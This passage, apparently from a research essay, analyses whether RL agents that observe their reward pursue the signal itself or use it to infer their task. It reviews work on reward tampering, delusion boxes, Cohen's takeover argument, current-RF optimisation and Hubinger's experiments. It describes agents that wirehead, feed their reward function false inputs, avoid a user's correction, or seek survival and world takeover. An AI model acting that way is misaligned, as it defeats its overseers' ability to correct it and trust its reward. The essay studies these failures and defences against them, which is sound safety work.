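The argument about protecting one's values also no longer applies once the weights are fixed, because pressing the button doesn't change them. A task-inferring agent has a different reason for restraint, since it could no longer learn its task from a corrupted display.

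The word "reward" is also ambiguous. Turner uses it to mean the training reward, the event that updates the network. A signal-pursuing agent with fixed weights pursues a number among its inputs, and no update follows from it. Even if Turner is right that agents don't come to value being updated, they might still come to value a high reading. The argument that selection alone doesn't determine the goal still holds, and it undermines any inference from high training reward to either signal-pursuit or task-inference.

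Turner's position is also narrower than his post's title suggests. A note added in 2023 limits the post to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE. Turner expects many agents to give reward some secondary weight, and acknowledges that some people value it strongly.

### Algorithms inside the trained network

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, objected that the claim fails even for model-free methods. Branwen's main example is the recurrent network that changes arms after five failures. REINFORCE has no model of the environment, but the network it trains may have learned to estimate whether the arms have swapped and to choose whatever then yields the most reward. In that case, a model-free outer loop has produced a model-based inner algorithm that optimises reward. Branwen compared this to evolution, which can't plan but produced people who plan how to win at Go.

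Branwen is right that the type of outer algorithm doesn't determine what the network learns to pursue. The bandit example shows less about goals, because its payment and reading are the same number. "Optimises reward" could mean that the network pursues the reading or that it uses the reading to find the arm that pays. Branwen also noted that learning could instead produce a short switching rule, which could replace the recurrent network and use a tiny fraction of the computation.

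In the discussion of Botvinick's work, Rohin Shah points out that a good policy must depend on its history when part of the situation is hidden. Agents that pursue the reward signal, infer the task or follow rules would all show this dependence, so we can infer little from it about whether the network searches over options internally.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, distinguished inner search from inner control in the same debate. A system that searches generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and picks the best, while a controller steers towards some outcome without comparing alternatives, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. A network that had learned to raise its observed reward in this second way would contain no inner search, but it might still interfere with the display if that raised the reward and was similar to corrections it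 had already learned. Failing to find search in a network is therefore weak evidence that it won't tamper. An agent that searches would be more worrying, because it could find a long and unfamiliar route to the reward channel.

### The argument from variety

The strongest theoretical reason to expect agents to follow their observed reward is that they train on varied tasks. An agent trained in one maze with one rewarded object can do well with a stored goal. If a hundred different objects were rewarded, it would need a hundred stored goals and a way of choosing among them. "Do what the reward input favours" works for all of them, and for objects that were never rewarded in training.

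The argument depends on what the agent can see besides the reward. If the walls are blue whenever the key is the rewarded object and green whenever it is the lamp, the network can store both goals and choose by wall colour without using the reward. If the mazes look identical whichever object is rewarded, the part of the network that chooses among stored goals has to use the reward, so the agent is no longer a fixed-goal agent as defined above. Later experiments measured how many training rewards an agent needs before it follows new ones.

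Turner conceded that, with a broad curriculum, solving mazes and writing sonnets might both reinforce reward-based thinking, while skills specific to one task would be reinforced only by that task. But Turner added that such training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities, and that wanting reward is only one of the motives that would lead an agent to do them.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits of a model become more common during RL and which training pressures are responsible. Its general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes those pressures quantitatively, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The team verified the framework empirically across several RL pipelines and models. It predicts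 that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

A simple calculation shows why the fixed budget matters. Suppose that training is spread evenly over $N$ environments, and that practising a strategy in one environment gives a fraction $c$ of the same benefit in each of the others. Compared with training on a single environment, the strategy then improves in each environment at the rate

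$$\frac{1 + (N-1)\,c}{N}$$

With 100 environments, a general strategy with $c = 0.5$ still improves about half as fast as before, while a local habit with $c = 0.01$ improves only about a fiftieth as fast. Variety therefore favors the general strategy mainly because local habits get much less practice.

*Physics of RL*, a separate and earlier toy model, works through the competition in more detail. It divides training episodes into those in which the model reasons about reward and those in which it relies on a skill specific to the environment. Let $p$ be the probability of reasoning about reward, $s_r$ the success rate when the model does so and $s_h$ the success rate when it doesn't. The expected reward is then $p\,s_r + (1-p)\,s_h$. If each of the three probabilities is a logistic function of its own parameter ($z$, $x$ and $y$), following the gradient gives equations of the kind the model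 uses:

$$\dot z = \alpha_z\, p(1-p)(s_r - s_h), \qquad \dot x = \alpha_x\, p\, s_r(1-s_r), \qquad \dot y = \alpha_y\, (1-p)\, s_h(1-s_h)$$

Each $\alpha$ is a learning speed. Reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it succeeds more often than the local skill. Each skill improves faster the more it is used. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it starts out more successful and the local skill is slow to catch up, or because it starts out equally successful and improves much faster.

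With many environments, progress in one carries over to the others. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant, and this relationship is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. The result also held in simulations with differing environments, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the local skills.

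The model relies heavily on the assumptions that every episode counts as either reward-seeking or not, that both routes can reach perfect performance, that getting better at one does not improve the other, and that the benefits carried over from different environments add up. *Physics of RL* describes several of these as unrealistic and proposes testing them on small language models in which researchers can set the relevant quantities. One commenter wanted the model to include the effort each skill requires. If reasoning about reward only helps an agent that already has the local skill, the extra reasoning may not be worth learning. The commenter also noted that arithmetic carries over well between environments too, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward.

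For agents with a reward input, the assumption of an initial advantage is reasonable, since an agent that ignores the display in the ten-pull bandit can only guess. But the advantage comes from using the reward, and agents that use it to infer the task benefit as much as agents that pursue the signal itself. The model's definition of reward-seeking also includes seeking reward for instrumental reasons. So I expect variety to make fixed goals less likely, but to do little to settle which kind of pointer replaces them.

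### What decides between equally rewarded strategies

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, helps to make this precise. Let $z$ now be an episode's score on some trait, and let $w$ be the factor by which an update changes the probability of that episode, with an average of 1. The change in the average trait score is

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]$$

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive if training makes episodes with the trait more likely. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the trait within episodes of the same kind.

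*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this equation on the internal features of a language model during 20 steps of RL on school mathematics problems. In one version, the researchers held each feature's scores fixed so that only selection could change the average. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which selection moved it, but the size and course of the change varied between features. The equation accounted accurately for the changes, which supports it as a description of how traits spread, although the features tested were not goals.

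The equation shows how signal-pursuit could spread in the bandit even though it earns no more than task-inference. Suppose that early in training the network ignores the display in 50% of episodes, acts as a task-inferring agent in 30% and acts as a signal-pursuing agent in 20%. With no lever, ignoring the display earns 5, and both of the other strategies earn 7.88 by switching after an initial 0. The average is 6.44. The covariance between signal-pursuit and reward is $0.2 \times (7.88 - 6.44) = 0.288$, so training makes signal-pursuit more common, but only because signal-pursuing agents read the display. Task-inference spreads for the same reason.

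One might expect the two to keep their ratio of 3 to 2. With an ordinary policy gradient they don't. If the network has a score for each strategy and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, the expected gradient for strategy $i$ is

$$p_i\,(R_i - \bar R)$$

where $p_i$ is its current probability, $R_i$ its return and $\bar R$ the average return. At the start this is 0.432 for task-inference and 0.288 for signal-pursuit, so the more common strategy gains faster although the returns are equal. If training follows this gradient in small steps until the network ignores the display in only 1% of episodes, task-inference reaches about 82% and signal-pursuit falls back to about 17%. Had signal-pursuit started at 30% and task-inference at 20%, the outcome would be the reverse. Strategies in a real network share weights, so these figures are only illustrative.

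Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of process rich-get-richer dynamics, and finds in a toy model that what a system learns can depend on which strategies it explores first. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a related point in its behavioural selection model, where the cognitive patterns an AI ends up with depend both on how training selects among them and on how likely each was to begin with. When two patterns have equal returns, their initial likelihoods have to determine which one the AI ends up with.

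Little is known about that factor for agents that observe their reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features affect how the agents behave there. If this extends to reward inputs, an agent's behaviour could depend on whether the reward is one number beside a large image or a prominent part of what the agent sees.

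An agent's inputs other than the reward probably also affect what it learns to pursue. A bandit network can learn about payments only from the display, so it may have no separate concept of a payment to pursue. A robot cook can see soup and salad, and can learn that the reward is about the food. I'd guess that agents like the cook are more likely to become task-inferring, but this is a conjecture about what is easy for networks to represent and doesn't follow from the training objective.

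### Terminal value at two levels

If an agent does pursue its observed reward, one could ask whether the reward is an end in itself for the agent, or whether it was one for the process that shaped the agent. People enjoy sweetness for its own sake, but evolution favoured the taste because sweet food supplied energy. Someone who chooses a diet drink may know that it has few calories and still want the sweetness. Sweetness is a terminal goal for that person, even though its link to energy explains why people like it.

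Within an episode, a trained agent may rank outcomes by their reward readings alone, and keep doing so when it knows that the readings no longer reflect the task. Observed reward is then a terminal goal for the agent in the inner loop. The outer loop may have favoured this ranking only because the readings tracked the training reward. The signal can loosely be called instrumental in the outer loop, but the optimiser has no aims, so the word describes only why training favoured the pursuit.

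The outer and inner loops require different experiments. To learn about the outer loop, researchers would change the training, for example by adding a lever that raises the display but not the training reward, and see whether the agent still learns to pursue readings. To learn about the inner loop, they would keep the trained agent's weights fixed and offer it outcomes in which the reading and the latent task reward differ. If agents trained with the lever don't learn to pursue readings, that doesn't show that agents trained without the lever valued the reading only as evidence.

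An agent could also pursue a high reading within an episode as a means to another goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that AIs might want to be deployed regardless of reward, or might want each action to be reinforced. If operators shut down agents with low readings, an agent that wanted to stay in use, or that had almost any other long-term goal, would have a reason to raise the reading. Tampering alone therefore doesn't show that an agent values the reading for its own sake.

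Better evidence would come from situations in which the agent's other possible motives give it no reason to raise the reading. On the last of the ten pulls, information about the arms is worthless because there is nothing left to decide. If nothing after the episode depends on the display, an agent that pulls the lever knowing it yields no payoff is not trying to learn about its task or stay in operation. It could still be following a habit. To exclude that, researchers could vary how the display is raised, so that the agent must pull a lever in one test, move a block in another and leave a switch alone in a third. A single preference for high readings would predict all three choices, whereas a rule-following agent would need a suitable learned response for each.

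A reliable pattern of choices may be enough to tell whether an agent will tamper, whatever one calls the state behind it. But nobody can test every situation, and evidence about the agent's internal computation could help predict its choices in the untested ones. Researchers might look for one internal quantity that predicts the reading and another that predicts the payment, then alter each separately and see which alteration changes the agent's choice. Being able to read off such quantities would be weak evidence by itself, as Mikulik and colleagues' comparison with untrained networks showed.

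This experiment also requires the network to represent the two quantities separately, and training in Case A did not require this. The network may contain a single prediction that has always been correct for both. There might then be no definite answer to which of the two it values, and its behavior when it first encounters a lever would depend on how that prediction extends to levers.

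## When an agent gains by manipulating its reward channel

An agent that values its observed reward may still leave the reward channel alone, because it doesn't know how to tamper with the channel or can't do so before the episode ends. Theorists have worked out when an agent gains by tampering, but mostly for idealised agents whose goal is part of their definition. We don't know a trained network's goal, so we need to ask whether each result also holds for an algorithm the network has learned.

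### Tracing paths from actions to reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to analyse reward tampering. These diagrams are graphs of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities whose sum it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can influence another. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

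In this framework, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would raise its observed reward. In a diagram, influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a diamond. If every path from it to a diamond runs through one of the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. Because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible, a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that there is one.

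The bandit with a display is a small example, here with only two pulls, $A_1$ and $A_2$. The circle $M$ is the hidden task, which determines which arm is good. Solid arrows run from $M$ and from each pull to that pull's latent task reward, $L_1$ or $L_2$. Each latent reward has an arrow to the agent's observed reading, $O_1$ or $O_2$. The state of the display, $C$, has arrows to both readings, and the first pull has an arrow to $C$ because one available action is pulling a lever that locks the display. A dotted arrow runs from $O_1$ to $A_2$ because the agent sees the first reading before it pulls again. Everitt and colleagues draw the same kind of dotted arrow for agents that don't know their reward function, because past rewards give these agents essential information about it.

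It remains to decide which nodes are the diamonds. If they are the readings, the path $A_1 \to C \to O_2$ leads from the first pull through the display to a diamond, and locking the display may be an instrumental goal. If the diamonds are $L_1$ and $L_2$, the only path from the display to a diamond is

$$C \to O_1 \dashrightarrow A_2 \to L_2$$

which runs through the agent's own second decision. The agent then has no reason to influence the display except to learn more from it. The arrows are the same in both versions, and so is the information available to the agent.

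Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard RL agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper. They define an RL agent as one that optimises its reward signal, so the readings are diamonds by definition. They also say they focus "solely on outer alignment", meaning the objective of the training process rather than the goal of the model it produces. Their conclusion applies to a trained network if the network is signal-pursuing. For a network trained in Case A, with an accurate display and no lever, we can't tell from the training code which nodes to draw as diamonds.

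### Changing the reward function or deceiving it

An agent can tamper with its reward either by altering the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, or by feeding that program false information.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first kind of tampering with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the reward program starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the program. Two other squares hold the values of a rock and a diamond, and stepping on either one switches its value between −1 and 1. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to 1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. The bandit's lever is also this kind of tampering, because the definition includes interfering with the program's output.

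In a second version, the program counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to the picture, as if sticking photographs onto the lens. It earns the most by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area. The program still works as its designers wrote it. Similarly, a self-driving car that found a bug in its GPS receiver could appear to be at its destination without driving there.

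An agent that deceives its reward function also deceives itself if it relies on the same observations, and it may need the information it loses. This deterrent disappears if the agent and the reward function use separate observations. That is often the case when the agent receives its reward as a separate number, since it can falsify the number and still observe everything else accurately. A bandit network can learn only from the display, but an agent that pursues the signal has nothing left to learn once the display is locked at 1.

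Both kinds of tampering differ from exploiting a reward that measures the wrong thing. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), which concerns models that grade their own work, points out that designers can fix a bad measure by specifying a better one, but that this doesn't help if the agent controls the measuring.

### The delusion box

An earlier thought experiment, from 2011, gives the agent complete control over what it observes. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, place a "delusion box" between the agent and its surroundings. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program $d_t$ for the box, which turns the true observation $o^e_t$ into the one that the agent receives:

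$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. A reward-maximising agent would program it to report the highest reward, 1, at every step, provided it is confident enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be its probability that there is a box, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects from honest work in a world with one. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Honest work is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes that it earns the full reward in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

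$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$, the agent uses the box at the latest when it is two-thirds sure that there is one.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. The first has a fixed goal that it checks against its observations, so it uses the box to produce observations that satisfy the goal. The second is designed to predict its observations correctly, so it makes the box produce a predictable sequence. The third is designed to learn as much as possible about its environment. It is the only one of the four that avoids constant use of the box, because the box would cut it off from the more complex world outside.

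A reward-maximising agent's use of the box follows almost directly from the agent's definition, so it isn't evidence about what trained networks pursue. The agent with the fixed goal is more informative. If the goal in a network's weights concerns what it sees, the network can ignore its observed reward completely and still have a reason to tamper with another input. For example, Mikulik's maze agent heads for red objects, and a piece of red film over its camera might meet its goal just as well.

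### The argument that a message can't be told from its meaning

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently capable agent would end up tampering with its reward channel even if its designers always gave it accurate rewards. Cohen explains the steps of the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

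Suppose a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has to learn what its reward depends on, and at least two models fit. In the distal model, the reward is the number on the box, while in the proximal model, it is the number in the camera's image. As long as nothing comes between the camera and the box, both models predict every reward equally well, so Bayesian updating never changes the ratio of their probabilities, however long the agent watches.

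The agent can distinguish between the two models by writing a different number on a piece of paper and holding it in front of the camera. If the reward matches the paper, the distal model is wrong. From then on, the agent does best by controlling what the camera sees and preventing anyone from ever interfering. Cohen thinks this would lead a very advanced agent to take over the world. The agent would use any available resources to reduce its chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, because nothing in its objective gives it a reason to stop.

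The experiment with the paper is less conclusive for an agent that treats reward as evidence. Such an agent could hold a third model, in which the number on the box is what matters and the camera reports it, sometimes wrongly. This model and the proximal one both predict that the reward will match the paper. They predict the same readings in every case and differ only in what the agent should care about, so no experiment can decide between them. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that when a reward is meant to tell the agent that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied us, and "no observation can refute that". Whether a trained network adopts the proximal model or the third one must therefore depend on its earlier training.

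Cohen argues that capable agents must optimise reward deliberately. In the interview, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to form hypotheses about what earns reward in each game, test them in the first few attempts, and use the results in the rest. Duan and colleagues trained their networks for almost exactly this situation. The example is a good argument that such agents must use the reward they observe, but not that they must optimise it deliberately, because a task-inferring agent would do all of this too.

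The paper makes six assumptions. Some of them are doubtful for a network with frozen weights, especially a small one.

| Assumption | How a network with frozen weights might fail it |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person | A bandit network may have learned only to ask which arm is good |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | It may explore only in ways that were useful in its training tasks |
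| It has no strong bias towards the distal model | A model of the game alone may be much simpler than one that includes the computer running it |
| Experiments that separate the models are cheap | In an episode of ten pulls, one experiment takes a tenth of the time, and the agent forgets the result when its memory is wiped |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an intervention, it is probably possible for an agent with enough actions | In a simulator, the available actions may have no effect on the reward channel |
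| An advanced agent can beat less capable opponents | A small network could not overcome people who tried to stop it |

Cohen accepts that the third assumption probably fails for an agent that only plays chess. The hypothesis "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than one that includes a planet, a computer and a program that checks for checkmate, and it's hard to see which pawn moves would test which hypothesis is right. The assumption is more plausible for agents that already have to understand cameras and computers for their work. Freezing the weights doesn't by itself violate any of the six assumptions, because a large enough network could form and test hypotheses in its memory.

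### Four conditions for manipulation

These arguments share the claim that an agent has a reason to manipulate its reward channel to get a higher reading if it values the reading, represents the channel as changeable, can change it, and looks far enough ahead for the gain to outweigh the effort.

A short calculation shows how the conditions combine. Suppose an agent has $n$ steps left and values only the sum of its readings, which lie between 0 and 1. Honest work gives an average reading of $h$ per step. Manipulating the channel takes $k$ steps, during which the display reads 0, and the agent believes that it will succeed with probability $q$. If it succeeds, the display reads 1 for the rest of the episode. If it fails, the agent goes back to work. Manipulation is better if

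$$q\,(n-k) + (1-q)\,h\,(n-k) > h\,n$$

which simplifies to

$$q\,(1-h)\,(n-k) > k\,h$$

The left side is the expected gain over the remaining steps, and the right side is what the agent gives up while it works on the channel.

An agent that already averages a reading of 0.9 and could lock the display in one step with certainty would need more than 10 steps left for tampering to be worthwhile. If it expected only a 50% chance of success, it would need more than 19, and if the attempt also took five steps, more than 95. An agent whose honest work brings only 0.5 per step would make the same five-step attempt with as few as 16 steps left. So signal-pursuing agents that are bad at their task have more reason to tamper, provided they are competent enough to do it. An agent with $h = 1$ has nothing to gain, and Everitt and colleagues make the same exception for reward functions that already give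 the maximum everywhere.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) tested simulated agents that planned by searching through possible sequences of moves on grids of between 7 by 7 and 20 by 20 squares. One square replaced all later rewards with the largest integer the software could safely handle, about $10^{16}$. Agents with limited computing power did not always find this square, but with a long enough planning horizon they consistently moved to it. The reward was so large that an agent hardly had to weigh losses against gains, so the experiment mainly shows that a planner must look far enough ahead to reach the square. It also gave the agents the goal of maximising reward, so the first condition held by design.

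Cohen and colleagues discuss short horizons, which they call myopia, as one remedy for tampering. But a trained network's horizon depends on the algorithm it has learned, so designers can't set it directly. Training on episodes of ten pulls doesn't reward planning further ahead, though the network might still try to raise later readings if an episode continued. The horizon also affects how dangerous tampering would be. Ring and Orseau found that when the environment can modify the agent's code, a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box behaves like one whose only goal is survival, because it must stay intact to keep receiving reward. An agent that values only reward from the current short episode has much less future reward to protect.

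To meet the second condition, the agent only has to predict a higher reading after some action. A network that treats the lever as a third arm can do that without understanding that there is a reward channel. The four conditions aren't necessary for tampering in general, since in Case B training teaches even a network without a reward input to pull the lever.

### What the four hypotheses imply

Suppose the last three conditions hold, so the agent knows how to alter the channel, can do so, and has plenty of time. A signal-pursuing agent then manipulates the channel whenever the inequality above is satisfied. A fixed-goal agent manipulates it only if something the agent wants depends on the reading, and a rule-following agent does so only if the opportunity triggers a response it has already learned.

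A task-inferring agent doesn't inflate the reading, but it still has a reason to influence the channel. Everitt and colleagues analyse a similar design, direct learning, in which the agent tries to maximise the reward its designers intended and treats the data they provide as evidence about it. Under certain assumptions, the agent's only instrumental goal for this data is to make it more informative. That is usually what the designers want, but the agent might also interrogate its user by force.

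This suggests a test in which the agent can repair a channel as well as break one. In the ten-pull bandit, suppose the display is stuck, the arms still give rewards as usual, and the agent can use one pull to repair the display. Guessing for all ten pulls earns 5 on average. If the agent repairs the display first, nine pulls remain, and the simple strategy from the earlier example earns $0.5 + 8 \times 0.82 = 7.06$. A task-inferring agent should therefore repair the display whichever number it is stuck at. A signal-pursuing agent should repair it if it is stuck at 0 and leave it if it is stuck at 1.

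| Agent | Display stuck at 1 | Display stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-pursuing | Leaves it | Repairs it |
| Task-inferring | Repairs it | Repairs it |
| Fixed-goal | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Rule-following | Repairs it only by chance | Repairs it only by chance |

Whether the task-inferring agent makes the repair should also depend on how many pulls are left. With three left, guessing earns more than repairing first (1.5 versus 1.32), but with four, repairing first earns more (2.14 versus 2). An agent that makes the repair only when at least four pulls remain is probably doing it for the information. As with the lever, these predictions assume that the agent knows the display is stuck and knows what the repair does.

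### Designing agents that use reward as evidence

If task-inferring agents have no reason to inflate their reward, designers might try to build such agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed agents that use the reward signal to learn a utility function, which they then try to maximise. A constraint on the agent's actions removes the incentive to wirehead. This constraint refers only to the agent's own beliefs, so the designers don't have to list the actions that count as wireheading.

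The difficulty with such designs is that the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how its evidence relates to that reward. Everitt and colleagues note that the designers have to specify this relation. If the designers get it wrong, the agent may trust corrupted data or ignore a genuine correction. A separate theory, of learning from corrupted rewards, covers what an agent can still learn when its data may be false.

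In meta-RL, the designers leave the network to learn how readings relate to the task. It learns this in the outer loop, where the optimiser has access to a training reward. But it can learn this only for the kinds of readings that occur in training, and in Case A none of those are false.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

Another remedy keeps the reward function but changes which version of it the agent uses for planning. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it for hypothetical programs that can rewrite all of their own code, and Everitt and colleagues call it current-RF optimisation. Let $\Theta_t$ be the settings of the reward function at step $t$. At step $k$, a standard agent and a current-RF agent try to maximise, respectively,

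$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The standard agent scores each future state $S_t$ with the reward-function settings in place at that time, so it gains by changing them. The current-RF agent scores all future states with today's settings. If it considers changing the settings so that every state gets the maximum reward, it still scores the resulting states with today's settings and finds no improvement.

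The agent's goal can still change whenever its settings do, so the designers must choose whether the agent takes such changes into account when it plans. If it does, it has a reason to prevent them. In the rocks and diamonds world, it would avoid the user and go on collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its current settings will always guide its actions, it has no reason to prevent or cause a change. It lets the user correct the program and then collects diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues prove both properties only under certain assumptions, such as that the settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if other people can see the settings and respond to them.

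Current-RF optimisation also doesn't address false inputs, since the current reward function would give a fake diamond the same reward as a real one. One solution is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that knows it has stuck a photograph to its lens doesn't believe there is a diamond in front of it. The reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly, which is hard if they are patterns of activity in a recurrent network.

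Agents that merely observe their reward face a more basic obstacle. To score an imagined future, an agent needs a reward function that it can apply to states that haven't happened, and a meta-RL network receives only a number for what it has just done. It could estimate the function in its memory and plan with that estimate, which would make it much like a task-inferring agent. But designers can't install this planning rule in a network whose inner algorithm comes from training. They can only train the network and check whether it behaves as if it plans this way.

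### Rejecting updates that the agent's own estimate disfavours

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of judging changes by current values into a method for deep RL. It screens the experiences from which an agent learns. The agent has a model $R_\psi$ that predicts rewards and a function $Q_\theta$ that estimates future return. Together they give an estimate of the return over a sequence of $n$ steps and beyond:

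$$\hat G_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R_\psi(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n, a_n)$$

When the reward from a new experience differs markedly from the prediction, the method makes two copies of the learner. It trains both for the same number of updates but includes the new experience in only one copy's data. It then scores the two resulting policies with the current estimate, held fixed. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience.

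In one test, the agent has to move a box upwards, but a faulty square gives a reward of 5, which the agent can collect repeatedly by pushing the box down. An ordinary learner does that. The screened learner predicts that learning from the 5 would lead it to push the box down, which its current estimate scores poorly, so it rejects the experience. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each, ordinary learners exploited such faults, while screened learners performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

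The method depends on the agent starting with good values. Opryshko and colleagues first trained the agents on data in which no exploit occurred. In the box task, 300 steps of this training were enough in every run, and without it the method did no better than ordinary learning. They also trained an agent without screening, using predictions from its initial reward model, which they kept frozen. It matched the agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so much of the protection in those tasks comes from the clean initial data. In a task where a bucket of water makes all tomatoes look watered, screening worked only when the researchers supplied a model of the world unaffected by this illusion.

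If the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true return for both copies, the method provably rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, but $\epsilon$ is not guaranteed to be small. The method also doesn't block an exploit that the agent already values, such as collecting rewarded boosts in a racing game instead of finishing the race. In the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with screening.

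The method would need changes to work for meta-RL. It treats surprising rewards as suspicious, but in meta-RL they are often how the agent finds out that it has a new task. The reward model would have to use the history of the episode to tell a new task from a broken display. The method screens changes to the weights, so it could help in Case B, where training would otherwise teach the network to pull the lever. In Case A, the network first encounters the lever after its weights are frozen, so there are no more updates to reject, and the readings from the lever enter the network's memory unchecked.

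## Changing the observed reward after training

Researchers can study how a trained network uses its observed reward by changing that reward and watching what the network does next. Hubinger proposed such an experiment in 2019. It is simple to run, but its results are harder to interpret than they look.

### Hubinger's protocol

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposes training an agent that receives its reward from the previous step as one of its inputs. The network needs a memory so that it can track its return over several steps if that helps. At test time, the researchers change only the observed reward and measure how far the agent keeps optimising the original reward and how far it switches to the new one.

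Hubinger wanted the same measurements from two comparison agents. One never receives its reward as an input. Before each choice, the other receives as input the reward that each available action would bring.

In the discussion under the post, Hubinger explained how to read the results. If training has stored the goal in the weights, the agent should either score well on the old reward and badly on the new one, or score badly on both. If the agent has learned to look up its goal, it should score badly on the old reward and well on the new one. Hubinger mainly wanted to find the conditions that produce this last outcome, and said that most of the experiments in the post "aren't really about reward tampering".

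Comparison agents that lack the reward input show how much it contributes. In the ten-pull bandit, where the arms give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.1, an agent without the input can only guess and earns a total of 5 on average. *Vintix* (2025) made a similar comparison for simulated robots, although it didn't alter any rewards. It trained a transformer on records of agents improving at their tasks, and a second version without access to the rewards. The second version performed significantly worse, so the first must have been using the rewards.

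An agent that sees its next rewards in advance has an easier problem. If the two arms pay independently, the probability that at least one is about to pay is $1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.91$. By always choosing an arm with a 1 next to it, the agent earns 9.1 on average over ten pulls, slightly more than the 9 it would earn if it knew the good arm from the start. It can do this without memory or beliefs about the task, because it only has to choose the higher number. If researchers altered these previews, the agent would presumably follow them at once. Comparing it with the ordinary agent would show how much the response to altered rewards depends on having to learn from past readings.

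Hubinger also suggested adding noise to the observed reward, or passing it through some function such as a randomly initialised neural network. Suppose such a function is in place during training, and the display reads 0.3 after a payment and 0.8 after none. The readings carry the same information as before, so the agent can still find the good arm. An agent that tried to make the reading high would choose the bad arm, and training would penalise it. Recoding therefore rules out the pursuit of high numbers, but the agent might still come to value the signal itself, in this case a reading of 0.3.

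### A cue and a display

Hubinger's interpretation doesn't distinguish agents that pursue the reward signal from agents that use it to infer their task, because both will follow an altered reward display if the values shown resemble those of a possible task.

Adding a cue to the ten-pull bandit illustrates this. Before the first pull, a light marks one arm, which is the good one in 95% of training episodes. The reward display is always accurate in training, so the agent has learned to rely on it.

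An agent that follows the cue and ignores the display earns $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$ per pull, or 8.6 in total. The best strategy uses both and earns about 8.88. Reading the display adds only 0.28 here, compared with 3.38 in the bandit without a cue. Training would reward the network much less for reading the display, and if training stopped early, the network might well ignore it. An agent with the fixed goal of pulling the marked arm is a serious possibility in this version.

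A task-inferring agent starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the marked arm is the good one. If it pulls that arm and the display reads 0, it multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{P(0 \mid \text{good arm})}{P(0 \mid \text{bad arm})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} = \frac{1}{9}$$

The odds that the marked arm is the good one fall to 2.1 after one 0 and to 0.23 after two. Both arms are equally informative in this problem, so the agent does best by always pulling the arm more likely to be good. It stays with the marked arm after the first 0 and switches to the other arm after the second.

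A signal-pursuing agent does the same. After two 0s, it expects a reading of 1 with probability 0.25 from the marked arm and 0.75 from the other arm. As long as both agents trust the display, they switch arms at the same time.

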